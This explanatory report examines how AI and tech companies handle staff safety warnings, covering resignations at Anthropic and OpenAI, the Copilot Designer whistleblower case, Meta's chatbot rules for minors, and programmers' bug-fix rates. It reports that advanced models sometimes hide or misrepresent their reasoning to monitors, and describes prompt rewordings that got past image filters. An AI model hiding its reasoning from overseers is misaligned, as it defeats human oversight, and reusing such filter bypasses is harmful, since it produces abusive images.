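Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic largely confirmed his last claim, about what his colleagues think. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that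 he also considered the risk from current models low. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, added that more senior employees are generally more worried.

Support from Hubinger and Marks makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as a lone malcontent. But that support concerns the danger of future systems, and none of the three described Anthropic cutting a test short or releasing a system with a known fault. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether their employer is handling a current release properly. Coxon thought that continuing was irresponsible, while Hubinger and Marks stayed to work on the problem.

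Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman has backed him. By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). A shared slowdown would ease the pressure on testing without putting any one company behind its competitors. Calling for one also lets executives agree that releases come too fast while they keep to their own schedules, on the grounds that a competitor would not wait.

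### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework (its policy on testing models for severe risks) and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his view that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take the care he thinks necessary.

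He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers plan slowly and add layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

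Releasing a model and watching it closely is often the only practical way to find very rare faults. But this method, called iterative deployment, depends on being able to undo the damage. OpenAI was able to replace a flattering chatbot within about a day, although this did not help anyone it had already harmed. The company could not undo what its agents had done at Hugging Face, an incident Robinson cited, which began during testing, before any launch. If he is right that failures are getting larger, fixing problems after release will work for fewer and fewer of them, and engineers will have to decide beforehand which ones are acceptable to discover that way.

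A spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The company also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security around research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The shelved Astra launch supports the claim about holding models back. Robinson's wider charge is harder to answer with examples, because he and OpenAI disagree about how much care is enough. He blames the pace and the method rather than negligence by his colleagues, whom he describes in Constantin's article as smart, hardworking people who "try to make good choices".

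### Fears about unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm*, reported that by November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

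According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Test logs would show how often this happens. If OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors read misleading reasoning, an alert may never reach the person responsible for triage.

The sources' fear that executives will choose profit over safety is a prediction. Several employees also thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority. Both could be true, since an executive can worry about superintelligence without knowing that a particular monitor failed. Marks was probably speaking mainly of Anthropic and of extinction, while the employees may have been thinking of particular test results that executives see only in summary.

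OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed a recent model's initial training to allow for more security work. This example is more informative than a general assurance because it describes something the company gave up.

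Micah Carroll, a safety researcher who still worked at OpenAI, gave the clearest warning about a particular product. He wrote publicly that GPT-5.6 "can also exhibit concerning forms of misaligned behaviors in agentic coding settings", as the aidatumpoint commentary notes. Because he named the model and the kind of work, other people could test his claim.

### What staff can say, and to whom

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox published the terms, Altman said he hadn't known about them, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements, but said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against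 anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

Equity can keep people quiet even without such a clause, because employees who criticize the company may lower the value of their own shares. Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Few people will give up that much, particularly now that Anthropic has gone public and OpenAI has filed to do so. Giving up the equity makes Coxon's motives more credible, but not necessarily his account of the facts.

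Employees also risk dismissal. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety group, the Wall Street Journal reported. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI hasn't said what the information was or who received it. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a safety test can contain dangerous instructions. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished them for carelessness or for raising a warning. The reason for an earlier dismissal is also disputed. In February, KFGO relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to allow erotica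 in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, protects some of these employees when they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A frontier developer may not punish them for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees need reasonable cause to believe the danger or violation exists, but they don't have to prove it.

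SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who comes across a problem may not qualify. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the matter, but not reports to journalists or outside safety groups. If the Journal's account is right, the law probably would not have protected the three researchers, however serious the information was.

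A rushed test would not usually count as a catastrophic danger in itself. But SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company committed to a certain test in its framework and then skipped it to meet a launch date, an employee could report that as a violation. If the framework is vague, staff have much less they can report with the law's protection.

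Large developers must also let these employees report such concerns anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on the investigation and any action taken. An employee whose warning had gone into a backlog would at least learn whether anyone was working on it.

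## A Microsoft engineer's complaint about Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, spent the winter of 2023–24 trying to get the company to fix or withdraw Copilot Designer, a tool that makes images from written prompts. He did not work on the product and tested it in his spare time, so a law like SB 53 would probably not have protected him even if it had existed. He kept dates and made his letters public, so outsiders can follow his complaint through the company.

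OpenAI trained DALL-E 3, the model that generated Copilot Designer's images. Microsoft added its own filters and offered the tool to the public, at first as Bing Image Creator. It introduced that name in March 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024).

### From desk to desk

Most of the dates below come from Jones's letter to Microsoft's board and its attachments, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), and from statements that he and both companies gave to GeekWire.

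| Date | What Jones did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2023 | Told his managers about a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards, then filed it in Microsoft's security incident system | Security staff closed the case the same day and suggested he write to OpenAI |
| December 9 | Sent the details to OpenAI through its website | He got no reply |
| December 14 | Posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, asking it to suspend DALL-E 3 | His manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded its deletion, and he deleted it |
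| January 30, 2024 | Wrote to three members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general | Both companies said his technique did not get past their filters |
| February 14 | Asked on an internal forum for senior leaders that Microsoft withdraw Copilot Designer | The post drew over 70,000 views, and the tool stayed up |
| March 6 | Wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Microsoft's board, and spoke to CNBC | Microsoft blocked several prompts by March 8 |

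He also met with staff of the Senate's commerce committee in February. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but would say nothing more, according to *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024).

On December 1, Microsoft's security team replied that it monitored the company's network and user accounts for cyberattacks, and that the report did not seem to affect either. The team may have applied its rules correctly in deciding that the problem was not its own, but it did not assess how serious the problem was. It also left Jones, an employee with no role in either product, to take the report to OpenAI, Microsoft's supplier. Microsoft later told GeekWire that a senior product leader had passed Jones's feedback to OpenAI, but did not say when.

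OpenAI said it had investigated the report as soon as it received it. That is compatible with Jones hearing nothing, since a company can investigate without replying, though the sender then can't tell whether anyone has read the report. Jones went public after only five days, much less time than security researchers normally give a supplier.

Microsoft's reason for having the LinkedIn letter removed remains unclear. Jones's manager promised him an explanation from the legal department, but Jones says it never came. In January, the company said it had wanted to test his concerns before he raised them outside the company. Jones suspected that Microsoft wanted to avoid bad press. He did not know whether anyone had delivered his letter to OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had an observer.

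His complaint also changed. In December he mainly reported a technique for bypassing safeguards, which both companies said in January did not work. By February he was mostly complaining about harmful images that people got without trying to. Given only the words "car accident", Copilot Designer produced an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. The January denials don't answer his March letters, because a prompt like this doesn't require bypassing a filter.

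OpenAI's October 2023 safety report on DALL-E 3 had disclosed a similar fault. Harmless prompts occasionally led an early version of the model to produce suggestive images, especially of women. Jones took this as proof that both companies had known about the problem before the release. The report shows that they knew of the tendency, but not that they knew how much of it remained in Microsoft's product.

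### A fault between the maker and the seller

Jones told O'Brien that the "core issue" was in OpenAI's model, but that people who made images through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful results because OpenAI had added its own safeguards. So OpenAI could retrain the model for everyone who used it, or Microsoft could add better filters to its own product much sooner.

Each company had a reason to leave the work to the other. OpenAI had already protected its own customers and did not receive Microsoft's complaints, while Microsoft, which did receive them, had not trained the model. Jones thought filters alone were not enough and wrote that the Copilot Designer team faced "an uphill battle" because of how OpenAI had trained DALL-E 3. Still, the December referral sent him to OpenAI, whose own product was safer. The security team was right that the model came from OpenAI, but Microsoft could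 have fixed much of the problem without OpenAI's help.

A Washington Post columnist had encountered the same gap that autumn. *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023) describes a prompt, found by the Canadian artist Josh McDuffie, that made Microsoft's tool draw politicians and members of ethnic minorities with their throats cut. McDuffie had avoided the word "blood" and asked for red corn syrup. OpenAI's own version of DALL-E 3 blocked the prompt, as did all but one of about half a dozen competing products.

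McDuffie sent the prompt to Microsoft's bug bounty program, which offered up to $15,000 for flaws in its AI. Two days later Microsoft rejected the report because it did not meet the requirements for a security vulnerability. He reworded it and Microsoft rejected it again. The columnist submitted it himself, got the same rejection email, and then tried a form for reporting problem images. A week later he had heard nothing, so he phoned Microsoft's chief communications officer. On November 27, Microsoft conceded that "there is more we could have done" and said it was reviewing its internal process. Its security staff closed Jones's case four days later.

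Jones found the channel for reporting AI problems no better. In his letter to the board, he wrote that the Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that went to five employees, with no tracking number or promised response time. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team. This is Jones's account of one conversation, and the leader may have been describing his own experience rather than a policy. If the leader was right, complaints that employees sent to the office did not reach the people who could change the filters.

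### A thousand messages a day

Jones told CNBC that the Copilot team was receiving "more than 1,000 product feedback messages every day", according to the Genetic Literacy Project. He said the team had only enough staff to address "the most egregious issues", and that Microsoft would have to invest substantially in its safety team to build the protections he wanted.

Microsoft has not publicly confirmed any of this. Jones was not on the team, so he probably heard the number from someone who was, perhaps when he met with its managers. The number covers all product feedback, which would include complaints about slow loading and requests for new features, and it may cover more of Copilot than the image tool. He also did not estimate what a full repair would cost.

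Even so, six or seven people could read a thousand messages in a day, at three minutes each. Investigating them takes more staff. If one message in ten describes a separate fault, and an engineer needs four hours to reproduce and trace each fault, that is a day's work for 50 engineers before anyone starts on a repair. A team of five has to choose which faults to investigate.

Choosing the most shocking cases first is a sensible way to start, because it is quick and should catch the images that no company could defend. But the cutoff depends on how many reports arrive. A team that can investigate 50 reports a day will reach the worst quarter of them when 200 arrive, but only the worst twentieth when 1,000 do. An image that is worse than 90% of the others would be investigated in the first case but not the second, although it is just as harmful in both.

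Ranking images by how shocking they are also means judging each one separately. One sexualized woman in a car crash looks minor beside a severed head. Jones sent the board more than 200 images because he thought they revealed a tendency in the model, and a reviewer who sees them one at a time, on different days, will probably miss it. The ranking also ignores who is likely to see the image. McDuffie had to work at his prompt, while a child doing a school project might type "car accident".

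Neither this kind of triage nor a shortage of engineers can explain everything that went wrong. McDuffie's images were about as egregious as images get, and Microsoft turned them away because they were not a security flaw. When Microsoft would not withdraw the tool, Jones asked it to add a warning and to change the rating of its Android app from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". Both changes require little engineering, but he says Microsoft made neither. A mature rating could have driven users away, especially in schools, so Microsoft's reason for not changing the rating was more likely commercial.

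### What Microsoft changed in March 2024

By March 8, two days after Jones's letters, Copilot Designer was refusing the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). It also refused to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles, and it warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. It still generated images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments and putting additional controls in place", Neowin reported.

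One of these patches, the block on "pro choice", prevents the images of demons and monsters that Jones had found, but it also stops someone who wants a poster for a rally, and it doesn't change the model's associations. Microsoft's earlier patches had not worked for long. It blocked certain terms in November 2023 after users made images with Disney's logo, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023), but Disney characters were still appearing four months later. McDuffie's exact prompt stopped working in December, but he got similar pictures by changing a few words.

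Microsoft never took the tool off the market. AIWI's *Shane Jones*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, found no public information on whether Microsoft or the FTC had acted on the requests in his letters. He had asked Microsoft's board to investigate the deleted LinkedIn post, the decision to keep marketing the tool without disclosing its risks, and the company's handling of reports of AI problems. He kept his job. OpenAI later met with him and publicly thanked him for finding that prompts in Morse code could produce images that were refused when requested in English.

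There was a case for keeping the product up. Jones had collected 200 bad images but had not measured how often they occurred, and the product may also have made millions of harmless ones. CNBC reproduced the problem, as did Tom's Hardware in *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, but its frequency remains unknown. Microsoft could also have restricted the product without fully withdrawing it. Google had just suspended images of people in its Gemini chatbot, after complaints about historically inaccurate pictures, and left the rest of the product running.

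### Whether publicity moved the fix

The timing suggests that press coverage prompted Microsoft to act. Jones had complained inside the company for three months, but several of his examples stopped working within two days of the coverage. Microsoft had two of those examples before CNBC's story. Jones had named "pro choice" and the prompt about teenagers with rifles in his internal post of February 14, three weeks before Microsoft blocked them. He had also discussed the problems directly with the managers responsible.

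Microsoft had responded to press attention before. The Post's columnist got an answer by calling the communications chief after the forms failed. In January 2024, Microsoft added protections to Designer after reporters linked it to fake nude images of Taylor Swift, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. These cases fit what practitioners told Wang, Datta and Dickerson about the power of bad press.

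Other explanations are possible. Microsoft's engineers may have begun work after the February post and happened to finish in March. The speed of the change isn't evidence either way, because blocking a phrase can take minutes. Jones also wrote to a regulator and the board on the day CNBC published, so nobody can separate the story's effect from that of the letters. This case may also not be typical, because if Microsoft fixed many other faults that winter after employees reported them quietly, no journalist would have written about them.

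Publicity can also increase the harm a problem is likely to cause. Once a news story has printed a prompt, thousands of people may try it, so a team that ranked problems purely by expected harm would give that prompt higher priority. That could justify blocking "pro choice" on March 7, but it would not explain why an internal post with 70,000 views had no visible effect, unless the team assumed that employees would not spread what they read.

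Outside attention probably got the named prompts blocked. There is no comparable evidence that it got anyone to retrain the model, change the age rating or repair the reporting channel in 2024.

### Reporting and review since then

Microsoft has since described a more formal system in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The company said that, before release, it reviewed and adversarially tested every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models to other businesses. It also said it had launched an internal workflow tool for documenting those reviews. This testing directly addresses the gap Jones encountered, because it checks a supplier's model before Microsoft sells it.

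The company went further in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), published that September. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that it rewrote its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, and organized them around models, platform services and applications. If each layer has its own duties, a team that builds an application on someone else's model should find it harder to treat a bad image as the model maker's problem. Microsoft also described a central process to check before release that teams have dealt with the risks, and an incident response program for failures and misuse afterwards. According to IT Brief UK, the company now wants oversight to continue throughout a product's life, mainly because AI agents can behave differently as their surroundings change.

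A stricter review before release might not have changed much for Copilot Designer, because OpenAI had already published the tendency to sexualize women. The reviewers would have needed the authority to hold the product until Microsoft's own filters caught sexualized images. The incident program is closer to what Jones asked for, a system that follows each report from filing to resolution. Whether it would work for someone like him depends on whether a report from outside the product team is assigned to someone, and on how that person ranks a picture like the one produced by the prompt "car accident". Microsoft's guide has no severity rating for harmful content.

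## Meta's chatbots and minors in court records

Shane Jones chose to publish his letters about Copilot Designer, but a similar dispute at Meta became public because a court made the company hand over its employees' messages. The employees had argued about whether AI characters, which are chatbots with a personality that people can talk to as companions, should be allowed to have romantic conversations with minors or to play minors in romances with adults.

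Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023 over dangers to children on its platforms. Meta released its companion chatbots early the next year. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) describes how the chatbots became part of the case. When the state asked for chatbot records, Meta objected that they were irrelevant and that producing them four months before the trial was "entirely infeasible". The objection was reasonable because the suit predated the chatbots, but Torrez won at a hearing on November 7, 2025. Some of the messages became public in one of his filings on January 26, 2026.

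### What staff wrote in early 2024

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes several of the court records. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to make and market romantic characters under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block these characters because "it sexualizes minors."

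In February, an employee whom the filing does not name described the views of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. According to the employee, Zuckerberg agreed that adults should not have romances with underage characters, and he wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers. That left room for romantic conversations with teenagers of any age, and possibly for explicit ones with older teenagers.

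A summary of a February 20 meeting gives some of Zuckerberg's reasons. He wanted Meta to explain its policy through "general principles of choice and non-censorship", thought the company should be "less restrictive than proposed", and wanted adults to be able to have "racier conversation on topics like sex".

In a March exchange between two employees, one wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group "pushed back stating Mark decision". According to the exchange, colleagues were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that people under 18 would be allowed to use.

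Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought the approach unwise. He worried that teenagers might come to use the companions mainly for sexual interactions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" he asked in an email, adding that a backlash was inevitable.

The recorded reasons fit the decision about adults, who have a fair claim to talk about sex with a chatbot, but they fit the decision about parental controls much less well. An off switch for parents would have given families a choice they lacked without limiting any adult's conversations. None of the quoted messages contains a separate reason for refusing the off switch.

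Safety staff had found the problem, proposed fixes and got the question to the top of the company, which is more than many practitioners in the interview studies managed. The person at the top apparently thought the problem was less serious than the staff did. Nobody in these messages argued that the controls would take too long to build or mentioned a growth target like the one OpenAI later set for ChatGPT.

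### How far the messages support the state's account

In the filing, New Mexico's lawyers wrote that "Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff". ("Integrity" is Meta's word for much of its safety work.) Their description goes further than some of the messages they cited.

| Record | Good evidence of | Weaker evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and Davis, January 2024 | What two senior safety staff recommended | What Meta then did |
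| Employee's message, February 2024 | What staff had heard about Zuckerberg's position | His actual position |
| Meeting summary, February 20, 2024 | What the note-taker understood | His exact words and full reasons |
| Two employees, March 2024 | Staff had asked for parental controls and been refused | Whether Zuckerberg refused them himself |
| Clegg's email | His opinion of the policy | How teenagers used the characters |
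| The state's filing, January 2026 | What New Mexico alleged | What happened inside Meta |

Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. He reportedly sided with the safety staff on underage characters for adults. The messages support the state on parental controls, but only at third hand, since an employee was repeating what other leaders had said about his decision, and managers sometimes invoke the boss to end an argument. Still, he probably did want fewer limits than his safety staff proposed, because the February summary and the March exchange both suggest this and came from different occasions.

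Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused Torrez of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit characters not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage characters for romance. This is a fair reading of the February message. But the reply that Reuters quoted did not address parental controls or non-explicit romantic conversations, and the safety staff seem to have lost on both issues.

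Outsiders can't easily assess the charge of cherry-picking. Plaintiffs choose the documents that help them most, and the full record might contain a better proposal than the off switch, or a good reason for rejecting it. But Meta has that record, and although it may have had legal reasons not to publish more of it before a trial, Stone defended the company using the same excerpts Torrez had chosen.

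Despite these limits, the messages provide evidence that interviews usually can't. People in those studies spoke from memory and usually anonymously, whereas the Meta messages have dates, and most have names and job titles. Sinha wrote his warning around the time of the launch, so he could not have used hindsight to make it stronger. Because the company had to produce the records, they also include messages from people who might never have agreed to an interview.

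Unlike an interviewer, someone reading court records can't ask follow-up questions. Meta was to be "less restrictive than proposed", but the published excerpts don't include the proposal, so readers can't tell how much Zuckerberg wanted to remove. Some decisions are never written down, and employees who expect a lawsuit may write less, or write mainly to protect themselves. Lawsuits also tend to follow scandals, so a handful of messages from one lawsuit can't show how often Meta's leaders accepted safety advice without an argument.

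### Standards that made the behavior acceptable

Part of Meta's policy had become public five months before the filing. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the document was more than 200 pages long and defined which chatbot behaviors staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products.

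These standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that they barred it from describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay. Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to Fudzilla's *Meta’s AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025).

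A rule like this keeps a problem from reaching triage. Suppose a contractor sees a chatbot flirting with a 14-year-old and checks the standards. The standards classify the behavior as acceptable, so the contractor has no fault to report, and nobody gives it a severity rating or an owner. The behavior could continue even while the backlog was empty. If contractors use the same rule to grade answers for training, the next model may learn to do the same.

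Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that Meta confirmed the document was authentic but said the passage was an error and did not fit its broader policies. The passage looks more like a decision that Meta came to regret than a drafting mistake. Whoever wrote it distinguished romantic talk from sexual talk, which takes some thought. Much the same distinction was attributed to Zuckerberg in February 2024, although no published message connects the two. Staff had also written in March 2024 about romance chatbots for minors as a product in development. An error is still possible in a document of that length, since each department may have checked only the parts it knew about.

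That rule allowed too much, and Meta's chatbots still broke it. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal found that they would engage in sexual roleplay with users of any age, and that some played overtly sexualized underage characters.

Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that a platform allowing a user to post troubling content is different from the platform producing it. She was mainly puzzled by a passage on race and intelligence, but her distinction also weakens the appeal to "non-censorship". A chatbot that declines to flirt with a child gives the user less than they asked for, but it doesn't silence anyone the way a social network does when it deletes a person's post.

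### What changed after publication

Meta removed the passages allowing romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. In a letter to Zuckerberg, Senator Edward Markey argued that waiting for Reuters showed Meta had no regard for child safety. That is a politician's inference about motive, and the messages from Sinha and Davis are evidence against applying it to the whole company. But he was right that Meta had waited, since the standards still allowed romantic conversations with children four months after the Journal's story.

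By the end of August, Meta had announced further restrictions, The Decoder (2025) reported. Its chatbots were to stop discussing self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers and direct them to professional help. Teenagers lost access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" and kept only those meant for education and creativity. A spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new rules "interim changes".

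In October, Fortune (2025) reported on parental controls for Meta's chatbots, 19 months after the employee wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected them. In January 2026, two years after the safety staff had asked for a switch that individual parents could use, Meta turned off AI characters for every teenager it could identify until it could build a new version.

Journalists probably prompted these changes, as they seem to have done with Copilot Designer. Considerable pressure also came from senators, who were asking questions, and from the New Mexico trial, which began only about two weeks after Meta removed the characters. Meta may also have learned from experience, and some of the later work may have begun before the story was published.

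In August 2025, Senator Josh Hawley demanded that Meta hand over earlier versions of its chatbot standards, incident logs, reports of adversarial tests, and anything prepared for senior leaders about the risks (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). His list is a good guide to what is missing from the public record. The earlier versions might show when Meta added the passage on children, and the logs might show whether anyone reported the chatbots' behavior as a fault.

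### The trial and the judge's order

The first part of the trial, before a jury, ran from February 2 to March 24, 2026. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), a report on Meta's testing, appeared during that period. The word "unreleased" matters because the purpose of testing is to find such faults before release, and a company that then holds the product back has acted on what it found. A bad test result is damaging if the company ships the product anyway.

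The jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. The total was $375 million, according to the state's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The judge had told jurors to count people under 18 who used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of its risks, or who would not have used it if informed. The verdict does not separate chatbots from Meta's other services.

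Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part himself in May. On August 6, he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning they unreasonably interfered with rights shared by the whole community, and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people. Only four of the judgment's 201 numbered paragraphs deal with chatbots. Biedscheid does not identify who rejected parental controls in those paragraphs, so the dispute over the 2024 messages remains unresolved.

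On August 26, Meta agreed to pay a much larger sum, $17 billion, and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives the maximum as $17.1 billion. The settlement ended a trial in Oakland, California, over teenagers' addiction to social media, so it doesn't show what the chatbot decisions cost Meta.

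Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, explained to Judge Biedscheid how both adults and teenagers could draw Meta's chatbots into sexualized conversations. Meta responded that people were not using the chatbots as instructed and intended. Biedscheid was not persuaded, because Meta had spent much of the trial describing how hard teenagers work to get around its age checks and other safeguards. He found that harmful or mischievous use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

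A team may give a problem a low severity rating because users have to break the rules to reach it. That is reasonable if few people will try, but much less so at a company that already knows its teenage users routinely break the rules.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. The order also requires Meta to prevent adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The restriction on adults covers what Sinha and Davis had wanted to block in January 2024, and the restriction on minors is stricter than the limit Zuckerberg reportedly favored that February.

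Neither rule can work fully unless Meta knows which users are minors. If it believes someone is under 18 but can't estimate an exact age, it must treat that person as under 18 until they prove otherwise. The order may also not cover Meta's chatbots on WhatsApp. The judge wrote that his requirements apply to Facebook and Instagram but not to WhatsApp, although the paragraph on chatbots names no platform.

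He refused the state's request for an independent monitor, so Meta will report on its own compliance every six months, and the state can return to court if Meta falls short. He recognized that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the case. He also barred Meta for five years from weakening the minimum standards he set unless the state agrees or the court permits it.

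The five-year period may not begin for a long time. Meta said after the ruling that it would appeal. The five years stop running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, and Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, reported that the company had no deadline for introducing the measures. In April, Meta had argued that the state's proposals would "infringe on parental rights and stifle free expression", and said it had already launched many of the protections, according to Fortune (2026).

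## Field data and experiments on which bugs programmers fix

The messages in the Meta case concern a few decisions by senior people. Large software companies also know which warnings their programmers acted on across thousands of bugs, and researchers have paid programmers to build the same feature under different instructions and then read the code. Neither kind of evidence relies on engineers' accounts of their own habits. Most of it concerns crashes and security flaws in ordinary software, where a fault can be traced to particular lines of code and usually takes minutes or hours to repair.

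### The same warnings, overnight and during review

Infer is Facebook's static analyzer, a program that looks for bugs by examining code without running it. It can detect, for example, that one function sometimes returns nothing and that another will crash when that happens. At first, Facebook ran it every night on all of its Android app's code. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 bugs to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers fixed almost none.

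The team then had Infer check each change when a programmer submitted it for code review, in which colleagues read a change before it joins the main codebase. Infer posted its warnings alongside the human reviewers' comments, and developers fixed over 70% of the bugs it reported. The analysis and the share of false alarms, which the team believed was below 20%, had not changed. Facebook had put the fix rate at around 80% in an earlier post.

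Facebook's developers were not surprised. A programmer whose change is under review has the code fresh in mind and expects criticism of it. A warning from the nightly list interrupts other work, so the programmer has to set that work aside and recall the details of older code. The warning may also reach the wrong person, because whoever wrote the faulty code may have left the company. During review, Infer reports only problems that the change itself introduces, so its warnings nearly always reach the right person. The team aimed for results within about 20 minutes, since a comment posted an hour later might come after the discussion had ended.

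This was not a controlled experiment, and the two sets of bugs differed. The bugs on the nightly list were already in the app and had survived testing and daily use, so they probably mattered less on average. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference in fix rates. If developers had fixed none of 25 bugs, the true fix rate would very likely have been below about 11%.

Facebook's experience with security flaws shows that a list of old bugs can work if someone is responsible for it. Another of its analyzers, Zoncolan, checks the website's code for security and privacy flaws. Its most reliable warnings go straight to the programmer as review comments. Less certain ones go to an on-call security engineer, who can block the change. The rest go on a list that security engineers work through, sending the real flaws to product teams with advice on how to fix them. In six months, Facebook's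 engineers dealt with 211 severe flaws during review and another 122 from the list.

Without an owner like that, a warning is just one more item on a programmer's list. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks in the backlog, and a very important signal can get lost among minor ones.

### Warnings and errors at Google

Google learned much the same lesson over several years, as Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) describe in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. In 2006, Google began running the FindBugs tool every night and posting the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers ever visited the dashboard.

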